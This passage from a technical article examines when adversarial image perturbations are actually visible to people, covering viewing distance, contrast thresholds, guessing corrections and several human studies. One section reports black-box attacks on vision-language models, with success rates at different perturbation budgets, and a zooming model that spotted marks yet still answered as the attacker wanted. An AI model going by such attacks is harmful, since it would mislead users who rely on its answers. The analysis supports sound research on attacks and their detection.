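| Zoom, flicker and doubled differences | 86.3% | Nearly 9 JND |

The gains were greatest for faint distortions. When participants compared an original with a version 0.25 JND away, they were right 52% of the time in the plain test and 88% with all three aids. Corrected for guessing, the detection rate rose from 4% to 76%. The same file can therefore pass one visibility test and fail another, with no change to its pixels apart from the doubling.

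Zooming helped only modestly in this experiment, but it could help much more with fine adversarial perturbations. On the desk monitor at 60 cm, the test pattern's contrast is about twice the detection threshold. A twofold bicubic enlargement halves the pattern's spatial frequency from 20 to 10 cycles per degree, which lowers the threshold from 8.0% to 1.8%. The stripes' contrast is then more than seven times the threshold. Blur and most compression faults are already coarser, so enlarging them makes less difference. Cropping can also remove the part of the picture where the perturbation is easiest to see.

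JPEG, the committee behind the image format, is standardizing these techniques in a method called AIC-3. According to *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025), the method enlarges each picture twofold, doubles the differences between the two versions and alternates them at 10 Hz, showing each for 100 milliseconds.

Testolina and colleagues tried a version of it on five photographs, each compressed by five methods at ten levels of quality, and collected about 440,000 answers. People reached the threshold of 75% correct at the fourth level of distortion without the aids and near the second with them. The aids roughly doubled sensitivity, whereas in the earlier experiment they nearly tripled the scale. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that even the test without aids let people switch between the original and compressed pictures in the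 same place, up to twice a second.

The researchers ran a smaller plain test on some of the pictures and fitted a curve to convert results from the aided test back to ordinary viewing. The fit was best with a separate curve for each combination of photograph and compression method. Dividing an aided threshold by two would therefore be unreliable for adversarial images, and a study of them would need its own plain comparisons.

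Doubling the differences also changes the perturbation being tested. A perturbation with a budget of 8/255 can then change pixels by up to 16 code values, so seeing it doesn't show that the original perturbation is visible. Enlargement and flicker change only the viewing conditions. An older JPEG standard, AIC-2, uses flicker alone. In the procedure it was based on, observers see a still original next to a picture that alternates with the original, and they pick the still one. Applied to an adversarial image, this would be a strict test of whether anyone could see the perturbation, but it would exaggerate its visibility to someone who opens the file normally.

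### A rating study with an ambiguous distance

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* describes what Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues believe was the first public collection of adversarial images with human ratings. They cropped 12 ImageNet photographs to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the network they attacked, and applied six attacks at five strengths each to produce 360 altered images.

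Eighteen people aged 21 to 54 took part after having their eyesight and colour vision tested. Each viewed all the images individually over three sessions of at most 20 minutes. The participants knew that the original image was always on the left and the altered one on the right. They rated the change from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

Fezza and colleagues then compared the average ratings with 18 measures of how much the pictures had changed. They fitted a curve to each measure before calculating the Pearson correlations below. The rank correlations reflect only how well each measure orders the pictures.

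| Measure | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (largest change) | 0.517 | 0.645 |
| L0 (number of changed pixels) | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L2 (Euclidean distance) | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| MAD, a model of visible distortion | 0.977 | 0.973 |

The largest change, which a perturbation budget limits, was the worst of the 18 measures. This is probably because some attacks shift every value by the maximum, while others make a few large changes and leave most of the picture almost untouched. L2 combines all the changes, so it gives the two kinds of attack different scores.

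L2 and PSNR have the same rank correlation because, for pictures of equal size, PSNR is L2 on a different scale. Their Pearson correlations differ because the fitted curve suited one scale better. Both did well in this test, which used one type of network, similar attacks and a fixed viewing distance.

High correlations also don't show where the visibility threshold is. The attacks ranged from imperceptible to severe, and one setting had an ε of 3, which is more than the whole pixel range on either of the common scales. Over that range, a measure can rank the pictures well and still fail to predict which faint changes people see. The study didn't report testing any pairs of identical pictures, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. If its participants had behaved like those of Men and colleagues, an unaltered picture would have scored slightly below 4 instead of 5.

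The viewing distance was about "7 times the picture height", and "picture" could mean the image or the whole screen. The paper calls the monitor, a Dell U2717D, full HD, which means 1,080 rows of pixels. According to the data sheet from Dell, it has 1,440 rows, each 0.2331 mm high. That leaves three possible readings:

| Height that counts | Viewing distance | Image pixels per degree | Finest stripes (cycles per degree) |
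|---|---|---|---|
| The 299-pixel image | 49 cm | 37 | 18 |
| The screen, set to 1,080 rows | 2.35 m | 132 | 66 |
| The screen, set to 1,440 rows | 2.35 m | 176 | 88 |

The viewing distance of 49 cm is correct only if the monitor ran at its full 1,440 rows. At 1,080 rows, the image would have been larger and the distance would have been 65 cm, but there would still have been 37 pixels per degree.

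On the first reading, the test pattern would have nearly three times its threshold contrast on a screen whose white is 80 cd/m². On the other two readings, one-pixel stripes would be invisible to practically everyone at any contrast, because even the sharpest-eyed observers in Ashraf and colleagues' study could resolve only about 117 pixels per degree. The ratings would then reflect only the coarser parts of each perturbation.

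The sources of the rule leave the viewing distance unclear. Fezza and colleagues took the rule from *General viewing conditions for subjective assessment of quality of SDTV and HDTV* (2012), a recommendation that the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, issued and then withdrew in 2020. It concerns television, where the picture normally fills the screen, and this suggests a distance of 2.35 metres. But an image 7 cm tall looks very small from there, and 49 cm is a natural distance for someone at a desk. The factor of seven is also unusual for high-definition television, since ITU (1998) specifies three picture heights for such tests.

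Anyone using these ratings to check ColorVideoVDP or HDR-VDP-3 would have to run the models for all three cases or ask the researchers how far from the screen people sat. Reporting the viewing distance in centimetres and the width of the image on the screen would have prevented this problem.

### Perturbations that bias people's choices

Veerabadran and colleagues asked whether perturbations designed to mislead networks also influence people. In their first experiment, which Elsayed and colleagues had published in 2018, 38 people sat in a dim laboratory, 61 cm from a screen. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns that cut short further processing. Participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

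Elsayed and colleagues showed people images at about 18 image pixels per degree, with a perturbation budget of 32 code values. They deliberately chose a perturbation large enough for people to notice on the screen, so the experiment did not test imperceptibility. On flat mid-grey, one-pixel stripes of this strength would have a contrast of about 50%, more than 30 times the threshold for someone with time to look.

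The experiment tested whether the perturbation pushes people towards a particular wrong answer. The control images used the same perturbation flipped upside down, which keeps the size of the changes but removes their effect on networks. People made more mistakes with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones, by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points. In another condition, with a perturbation budget of 40, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the intended class more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than obscure the image.

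The way the researchers prepared the photographs affected how visible the perturbations were. They compressed each photograph's code values into the range from 40 to 215 to leave room for the changes. They also noticed that attacks seemed to exploit dark regions, where the same ε can look larger, as expected from the display curve.

#### Smaller budgets online

The later experiments used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 code values. Nearly 400 people took part in each of the three main ones, using their own computers and with no time limit. They saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. In one experiment, the two versions carried perturbations towards different classes, such as cat and truck, and the question alternated between those classes. This rules out the possibility that people simply picked the more distorted picture.

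Even at a budget of 2, people favoured the version that the networks favoured. In the experiment with two target classes, they did so in 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations. Detecting a bias of two percentage points requires a lot of data. Each person completed 96 ordinary trials. If these were divided equally among the four budgets, there were about 9,300 trials at a budget of 2, and chance would typically move the result by only about half a percentage point.

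The result shows that changes this small can reach the visual system and affect a judgement, which counts against treating a budget of 2/255 as invisible in all conditions. It doesn't give a detection rate, because an observer could see both perturbations clearly and still score 50% for having no idea which omelette looks more like a cat, or could lean towards one picture without noticing any change.

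The two pictures can also differ from each other by more than the budget. With a budget of 2, if one version raises a value by 2 and the other lowers it by 2, they differ by 4 code values. They are therefore easier to tell apart than an original and a picture altered by at most 2.

In a control experiment, people found the adversarial pictures more distorted than pictures with the mirrored perturbation at the same budget. Mirroring changes only where the perturbation falls on the photograph, so its position affected how visible it was.

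To exclude inattentive people, Veerabadran and colleagues included eight trials with an obvious answer, such as an unaltered dog next to a cat. A person with a washed-out screen would pass these easily. A visibility study would need a different check, such as a faint pattern that people should be able to see on a reasonable screen at a reasonable distance.

#### Robust to resizing, but not equally visible

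To allow for participants' different screens and distances, the researchers transformed the picture at random at each step of the attack. They rotated it by up to 30 degrees, resized it to between half and full width, and shifted it by up to a quarter of its width. They adjusted the perturbation to raise the average score for the target class over such transformations, while keeping it within the budget.

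This covers a twofold range of sizes, but the viewing distances that Li and colleagues measured online varied almost fourfold, not counting differences in screen size.

A perturbation's visibility can change even when its effect on a network doesn't. Suppose a grey picture has stripes two image pixels wide, alternately 2 code values above and below 128. Halving its width by averaging makes the stripes one pixel wide but leaves the change at 2, so a network still receives the pattern at full strength.

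For a person at the desk monitor, moving from 60 to 120 cm away is equivalent to halving the picture. The strongest wave in the stripes has a contrast of about 4.3% at both distances. At 60 cm the stripes have 10 cycles per degree and the contrast threshold is 1.8%, so they are visible. At 120 cm they have 20 cycles per degree and the threshold is 8.0%, so the viewer sees plain grey.

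## Judge or state a claim of imperceptibility

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, human participants detected over 80% of the altered pictures in one experiment and 27% in another. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the experiments used different pictures, attacks and questions.

### Results at 8/255

The highest figure comes from Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They recruited 330 people online, showed each person 50 bird pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, one at a time, and asked whether each picture had a perturbation. The pictures were ten photographs, each shown unaltered and attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the changes at 1/255, but detected most of those at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

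*An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) studies perturbations that protect photographs of faces by making it harder to train an image generator to imitate the person. In its user study, 26 volunteers saw each altered photograph next to its original and had to say which one was altered or that both were the same. They answered correctly 35% of the time for perturbations of 4/255, 60.8% for 8/255 and 88.3% for 16/255.

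*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figure. The paper studies attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Participants labelled 25 attacked and 25 unaltered pictures as "perturbed" or "clean", and identified 27.4% of the attacked pictures at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) measured how strong changes to photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat had to be before people noticed them. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change and stopped when they noticed it. For a fast gradient sign attack on the panda, the median threshold was 4 code values, half the CIFAR-10 budget.

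| Study | Pictures | Task | Result | False alarms | Viewing conditions reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Birds, 224 × 224 | Judge one picture at a time | Over 80% detected at 8/255 | In a graph, without a number | None |
| Xu and colleagues | Faces | Compare with the original; "same" allowed | 60.8% correct at 8/255 | Unknown; no identical pairs | Original shown alongside |
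| Zhao and colleagues | Photographs | Judge one picture at a time | 27.4% detected at 8/255 | 6.9% | None |
| Sen and colleagues | Panda, 299 × 299 | Strengthen the change until it is just noticeable | Median threshold of 4/255 | Partly covered by an attention check | Computers and tablets, no phones |

None of the four papers gives the viewing distance, the screen's pixel size or the enlargement, so the number of image pixels per degree of visual angle is unknown for all four.

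### Correct for guessing and caution

The 27.4% looks like evidence that most of the attacked pictures pass as clean. But the participants of Zhao and colleagues seldom called any picture perturbed. At 8/255 they did so for about 17% of the pictures, although half were attacked. The sensitivity measure d′ separates eyesight from this caution:

d′ = z(0.274) − z(0.069) = −0.60 + 1.48 = 0.88

In a forced-choice test, the same sensitivity would give about 73% correct, close to the 75% that defines one just-noticeable difference. At 16/255, where false alarms fell to 2%, d′ is about 1.85, which corresponds to 90% correct. These conversions are rough because they use group averages and people differ in how cautious they are, but they suggest that the perturbation was near the detection threshold at 8/255 and well above it at 16/255.

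Redgrave and Czajka do not report a false-alarm rate. With a detection rate of 80%, d′ would be 2.3 if the false-alarm rate were 7%, and 1.4 if it were 30%. The lower rate is more likely, because participants who often called clean pictures perturbed would also have called many pictures perturbed at 1/255, where they almost always missed the change. These participants therefore probably detected the changes better than Zhao and colleagues' participants did.

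The participants also had more help. They saw an example at 8/255 before starting, so they knew what to look for, and they saw each bird in five versions, so they could compare pictures from memory. Four fifths of the pictures were perturbed, which may have made them more willing to report a perturbation.

The three-way choice in the face study makes its percentages ambiguous. The two pictures in every pair differed, so "same" was always wrong. People who saw no difference would score 0% by always answering "same", 33% by choosing evenly among the three answers, and 50% by always picking one of the two pictures at random. A score of 60.8% could therefore mean that people detected the change in 61%, 41% or 22% of pairs, depending on how they answered when they saw no difference.

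Xu and colleagues treat the 35% accuracy at 4/255 as chance performance and conclude that the perturbation is indistinguishable in practice. That would be right if volunteers who saw no difference chose evenly among the three answers. But if those volunteers always answered "same", the change was detected in 35% of pairs. A breakdown of the wrong answers and a test with some pairs of identical pictures would help to settle this.

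The study also reports z-scores of −0.39, 0.28 and 1.23 for the three budgets as complementary evidence. Converting the percentages directly gives almost the same values (−0.39, 0.27 and 1.19), so the z-scores add little.

In the panda experiment, every trial eventually contained a change, so there was no ordinary false-alarm rate. Four attention checks partly made up for this. In each, the picture stayed unaltered for the first 19 key presses and became very noisy on the 20th. Sen and colleagues kept only the 42 of 68 people who stopped between presses 18 and 22 in all four checks, which would have excluded anyone who regularly imagined changes and so stopped too early.

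The way the panda changed on screen probably made the perturbation easier to notice. Under the scaling that Sen and colleagues describe, each key press added about a quarter of a code value, and the software rounded the result. The visible picture therefore changed only about every fourth press, when nearly all its values jumped by one at once. Seeing such a jump in a fixed place is more like taking a flicker test than inspecting a single file.

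### Attack, picture and task also change the result

A change of attack alone can produce a gap as large as the one between 27% and 80%, so differences in screens and viewing distances may not explain it.

In a second test, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. They told participants that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed.

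| Attack | Share selected | Average change, in code values |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 14 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 10 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 8 |

The average changes come from the paper's main comparison of the attacks. AnyAttack was much easier to spot than SSA-CWA even though its average change was slightly smaller, so neither the budget nor the average predicts visibility well.

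The shares are not detection rates, because all 40 pictures had a perturbation and participants had to select half of them. The four shares would average 50% however many perturbations participants saw. A participant could have seen the perturbation in every M-Attack picture and still selected none of them because the other attacks looked worse.

The picture and the pattern of the changes matter just as much. The people who noticed the panda attack at 4 code values needed 35 to notice a small patch on the cat. In other tests, Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph. The median threshold was 62 code values when the changes were scattered at random, but 37 when they were around the eyes. On the panda, the median was 57.5 for 288 scattered red values and 31 when the same number of changes covered all three colours of 96 pixels. When only one red value changed, participants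 noticed nothing even at 128 and gave up in about half the trials.

These thresholds come from the same people in the same session, so differences in equipment explain little of the variation. By the earlier calculations, moving from 60 to 120 cm makes the test pattern disappear, so viewing conditions could have an equally large effect. We therefore can't tell from the four studies how much of their disagreement comes from viewing conditions. Researchers could measure this by showing the same files to the same people at two distances and asking the same question each time.

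### Thresholds from the researchers' own inspection

Some papers base their thresholds on what the researchers could see. In *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), Luo, Boix and colleagues looked at a few hundred attacked ImageNet pictures and judged that the fast gradient sign attack becomes visible when the largest change reaches about 15. They put the limit at 100 for an attack that concentrates its changes on the object. They call these values rough estimates that depend heavily on the picture and the network.

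The paper gives no unit, but the numbers must be code values, because no change could exceed 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure of 15 is almost four times the panda threshold for the same kind of attack. The difference may come partly from how the two were defined. Luo and colleagues describe the other attack's limit as the point where the change is slightly visible in almost all cases, whereas the panda threshold is the point where half the participants had noticed the change.

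The networks still classified 10% to 20% of pictures correctly when the changes were at most slightly visible, so the paper concludes that some pictures have no imperceptible adversarial perturbation. This is its main use of the threshold, and it doesn't depend much on the exact value. With a maximum change of 5.3, the fast gradient sign attack left accuracy at 9% to 18%.

Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, speculate from a "preliminary inspection" that people start to notice the change at or above 0.02, the upper limit of what they call small perturbations. They divide code values by 255, so 0.02 corresponds to about 5 code values. The estimate of 15 code values is therefore about three times as large, but someone who compared 15 with 0.02 without checking the scales would think it was 750 times as large.

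Researchers who inspect their own attacks know what the perturbation looks like, which may make them better than others at spotting it. They also have a reason to hope it is invisible. Their estimates are useful for choosing which perturbation budgets to test with observers, but they can't replace the test.

### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

In a paper, "imperceptible" could mean that the people in its study didn't notice the perturbation, that a typical viewer wouldn't, or that no one could under any conditions, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

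#### To the people in the study

A claim that particular viewers missed a perturbation under particular conditions needs only a suitable test and enough trials. Redgrave and Czajka can say that their participants almost always missed changes of 1/255 in bird photographs. Their claim applies only to those people, pictures and screens, and it still needs a false-alarm rate.

#### To a typical viewer

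To test a claim of imperceptibility, a study needs participants who resemble the people the claim is about and who view the images under similar conditions. Online studies have an advantage because participants use their own screens and sit where they like. A laboratory study at one fixed distance gives a more precise threshold, but few people may view images under those conditions. If an online study records distance and enlargement, readers can tell which viewing conditions its result covers.

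The instructions given to viewers also affect how many detect a perturbation. People who are told that a picture may be perturbed look for faults, which most people don't do when they open a photograph. If few of the people searching detect the perturbation, that is good evidence that casual viewers would miss it too, but a high detection rate doesn't show that casual viewers would notice it.

#### To anyone, under any conditions

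A single counterexample refutes the claim that every perturbation within a budget is imperceptible. Suppose a PNG file contains stripes one image pixel wide, with alternating code values of 127 and 129. Each value differs from mid-grey (128) by one, the smallest whole-number budget. On an sRGB screen in a dark room, the stripes have a contrast of about 1.7%. Because they have hard edges, their fundamental sine-wave component has a higher contrast, about 2.2%.

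The table shows what happens when a viewer 60 cm from the 96-dots-per-inch monitor enlarges the image by copying pixels. The thresholds are from castleCSF, for a white luminance of 80 cd/m².

| Enlargement | Cycles per degree | Threshold | Contrast ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8.0% | 0.27 |
| Twofold | 10 | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| Fourfold | 5 | 0.64% | 3.4 |
| Tenfold | 2 | 0.40% | 5.4 |

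At the original size, the stripes are far too faint to see. At twofold enlargement they are close enough to the visibility threshold that the model's typical error, a factor of 1.5, could put them on either side of it. At fourfold and tenfold they should be visible even allowing for that error. So even a perturbation limited to 1/255 is not certain to be invisible to everyone.

A perturbation of 1/255 may still be invisible on a photograph, because texture can mask the stripes. By the masking formula in ColorVideoVDP, with the same illustrative weight as before, texture of similar coarseness and roughly 7% contrast would bring the stripes, enlarged tenfold, down to the threshold of visibility. Much fur and gravel has more contrast than that. Zooming in doesn't remove the masking, because the texture grows along with the perturbation. A clear sky masks the stripes much less.

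The argument also assumes that the screen displays each code value directly, without dithering. Dithering preserves the enlarged pattern on average, but its grain may hide the pattern. The counterexample therefore works best on a true 8-bit screen with a plain picture.

If "any conditions" includes image-processing software, a claim of imperceptibility holds only for identical files. Anyone with both files can subtract one from the other and multiply the differences until they are obvious.

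### What ε can and can't do

Researchers use ε for two purposes, and some want to replace it. One purpose is to set a standard limit for testing, which requires no claim about vision. Two laboratories can attack two classifiers under exactly the same limit, and anyone can check that limit in the saved files. Reddy and colleagues use ε this way when they measure accuracy over a range of budgets, and they acknowledge that the usual distance measures don't necessarily match perceived similarity.

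Visibility still affects which budgets are worth testing. Redgrave and Czajka compared defences on the bird photographs, including standard adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked pictures. Their own variant leaves the parts of each picture that matter most for recognition unperturbed during training. These are the accuracies under attack for one type of network:

| Training | 1/255 | 8/255 |
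|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.15% | 0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 27.8% | 4.6% |
| Their variant, with automatic selection of regions | 44.0% | 1.6% |

The variant is better at a budget people almost always miss and worse at one they usually notice. The result at 1/255 may matter more for a system with attentive human operators. In a fully automatic system, nobody is there to notice the change, so a visible attack does just as much damage. Redgrave and Czajka argue for paying more attention to small budgets. They also report results at several budgets, which is useful for both kinds of system.

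ε is most reliable as a proxy for human perception when comparing perturbations from the same attack. In the three studies that tested several budgets with one set of pictures, people detected larger perturbations more often. Halving the budget of a given attack should therefore make its perturbations harder to see.

A pixel budget is a much less reliable guide to visibility across different patterns. Sen and colleagues show that a budget of 8/255 can include visible attacks and exclude invisible ones. The panda attack is within the budget, but people notice it from 4/255. The small patch on the cat makes a standard classifier label the image "lynx" at 20/255, while the median participant notices nothing until 35/255. Testing a defence only at 8/255 would therefore miss the patch attack.

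They call for a reassessment of how researchers define attacks, but acknowledge that they can't say which measure would be correct. They compared the candidate measures by taking each one's value at the human threshold for ten patterns and dividing the largest value by the smallest. A perfect measure would give a ratio of 1.

| Measure | Ratio, by picture |
|---|---|
| Largest change (L-infinity) | 14 to 14.3 |
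| 3-norm (cube root of the summed cubes) | 11.2 to 17.8 |
| Euclidean distance | 90 to 143 |
| Features of a neural network | 355 to 854 |
| 1 − SSIM | 11,786 to 56,933 |

By this test, L-infinity is among the best measures, though all of them do poorly. Yet Fezza and colleagues found it the worst of 18 measures at predicting ratings of real attacks. The test's choice of patterns probably explains the conflict. Two of the ten patterns changed a single value, so any measure that adds up changes over the whole picture gives a tiny result for them. This doesn't happen with attacks that change most of a picture.

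The evidence supports keeping ε for comparing classifiers, and testing claims about what people can see with human observers or with vision models that include viewing distance. Another formula based only on pixel values would also leave out the viewing conditions.

### Who controls the viewing

An attacker chooses the picture, the perturbation and the file format, and can avoid pictures with smooth areas such as skies, where a perturbation is easier to see. If the picture appears on the attacker's own web page, the attacker also chooses its initial size. The viewer controls the screen and the distance, and can usually zoom in. Someone who suspects a perturbation may therefore be able to see it even if it is invisible at the picture's original size.

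Reducing the perturbation budget makes an attack less visible but also weaker, so an attacker who needs a larger budget has to accept a higher risk of detection. In one comparison by Zhao and colleagues, M-Attack-V2 succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, a leading vision-language model, 68% of the time at 16/255, 44% at 8/255 and 13% at 4/255.

Inspectors usually lack the original, and most of the files they see are clean. Suppose one file in 1,000 is attacked and an inspector performs like the participants in Zhao and colleagues' study at 8/255. Among 1,000 files, the inspector would flag about 69 clean ones and have a 27% chance of catching the attacked one, which is about 250 false alarms for every attack caught. If detection rose to 80% and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, there would still be about 86 false alarms per catch.

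A program may also inspect the image. Zhao and colleagues describe how GPT-o3, a model that can zoom in on parts of a picture, sometimes detected suspicious marks and examined them, but its final answer was still close to what the attacker wanted.

People add perturbations to their own face photographs to stop others from training image generators on them. Friends should still see a normal photograph, so the relevant test for them is ordinary viewing. But someone who wants to train a generator on the photograph has a reason to look closely, and Xu and colleagues point out that a fixed pattern may leave traces that a skilled person could analyse and remove. A perturbation that friends don't notice can therefore still fail to protect the photograph from an expert.

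### Judge a claim with missing details

When a paper omits the viewing conditions, a reader can often estimate a plausible range. For example, Redgrave and Czajka's bird pictures are 224 pixels wide. Their finest stripes would have 15.6 cycles per degree at original size on the 96-dots-per-inch monitor, viewed from the 47 cm that Li and colleagues found to be the average distance online. The stripes would have about 9 cycles per degree on a phone at 30 cm, with the picture fitted to the width of the screen.

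| Setup | Threshold | Stripes of ±1: contrast ÷ threshold | Stripes of ±8: contrast ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, original size | 4.5% | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Phone, fitted to the screen | 1.5% | 1.5 | 12 |

These figures are for plain mid-grey and a white of 80 cd/m². Stripes of ±8 would be visible in both setups, and stripes of ±1 would be near or below the threshold, even without masking by feathers and leaves. That fits the reported results, but it doesn't confirm how participants viewed the pictures. If the same stripes had been visible in one setup but not the other, the claim would have depended on details that the paper leaves out.

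If a paper reports only a perturbation budget and no tests with observers, "imperceptible" means little more than that the changes are numerically small. A PSNR above a fixed cut-off doesn't add much, because it doesn't account for viewing conditions either.

### What to report

The left column lists what a reader needs in order to check a claim. The right column fills it in for an invented study.

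| Report | Example |
|---|---|
| Attack and saved files | PGD at 4/255, saved as 8-bit PNG; largest change 4 code values, root-mean-square change 3.1 |
| Pictures | 40 ImageNet photographs, 224 × 224 pixels when attacked |
| Enlargement | None; one screen pixel per image pixel |
| Distance | 60 cm, with a chinrest; pixel spacing 0.265 mm, so 40 image pixels per degree |
| Light | White 120 cd/m², black 0.1 cd/m², gamma 2.2, reflected room light 1 cd/m², all measured |
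| Screen | True 8-bit panel, automatic picture adjustments off |
| Observers | 30 adults with 20/20 eyesight or better |
| Task | Pick the altered picture from a side-by-side pair with the original; 5 seconds, no zooming |
| Result | 640 of 1,200 correct (53%); 95% confidence interval 50.5% to 56% |
| Exceptions | One photograph of a clear sky: 25 of 30 correct |

A forced-choice test needs no separate false-alarm rate, because guessing gives 50% correct. Corrected for guessing, a score of 53% means observers detected the perturbation in about 7% of trials, with an interval of roughly 1% to 12% if the trials are independent. Luck is unlikely to explain the sky photograph's score, which is too far above 50% even with 40 pictures tested.

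The study could then claim that "at 40 image pixels per degree, observers comparing each picture with its original for five seconds rarely detected the perturbation, except on a clear sky." The claim doesn't cover a reader who opens the same files at 200% zoom, which halves the image pixels per degree to 20. The observers would have to repeat the test at that size.
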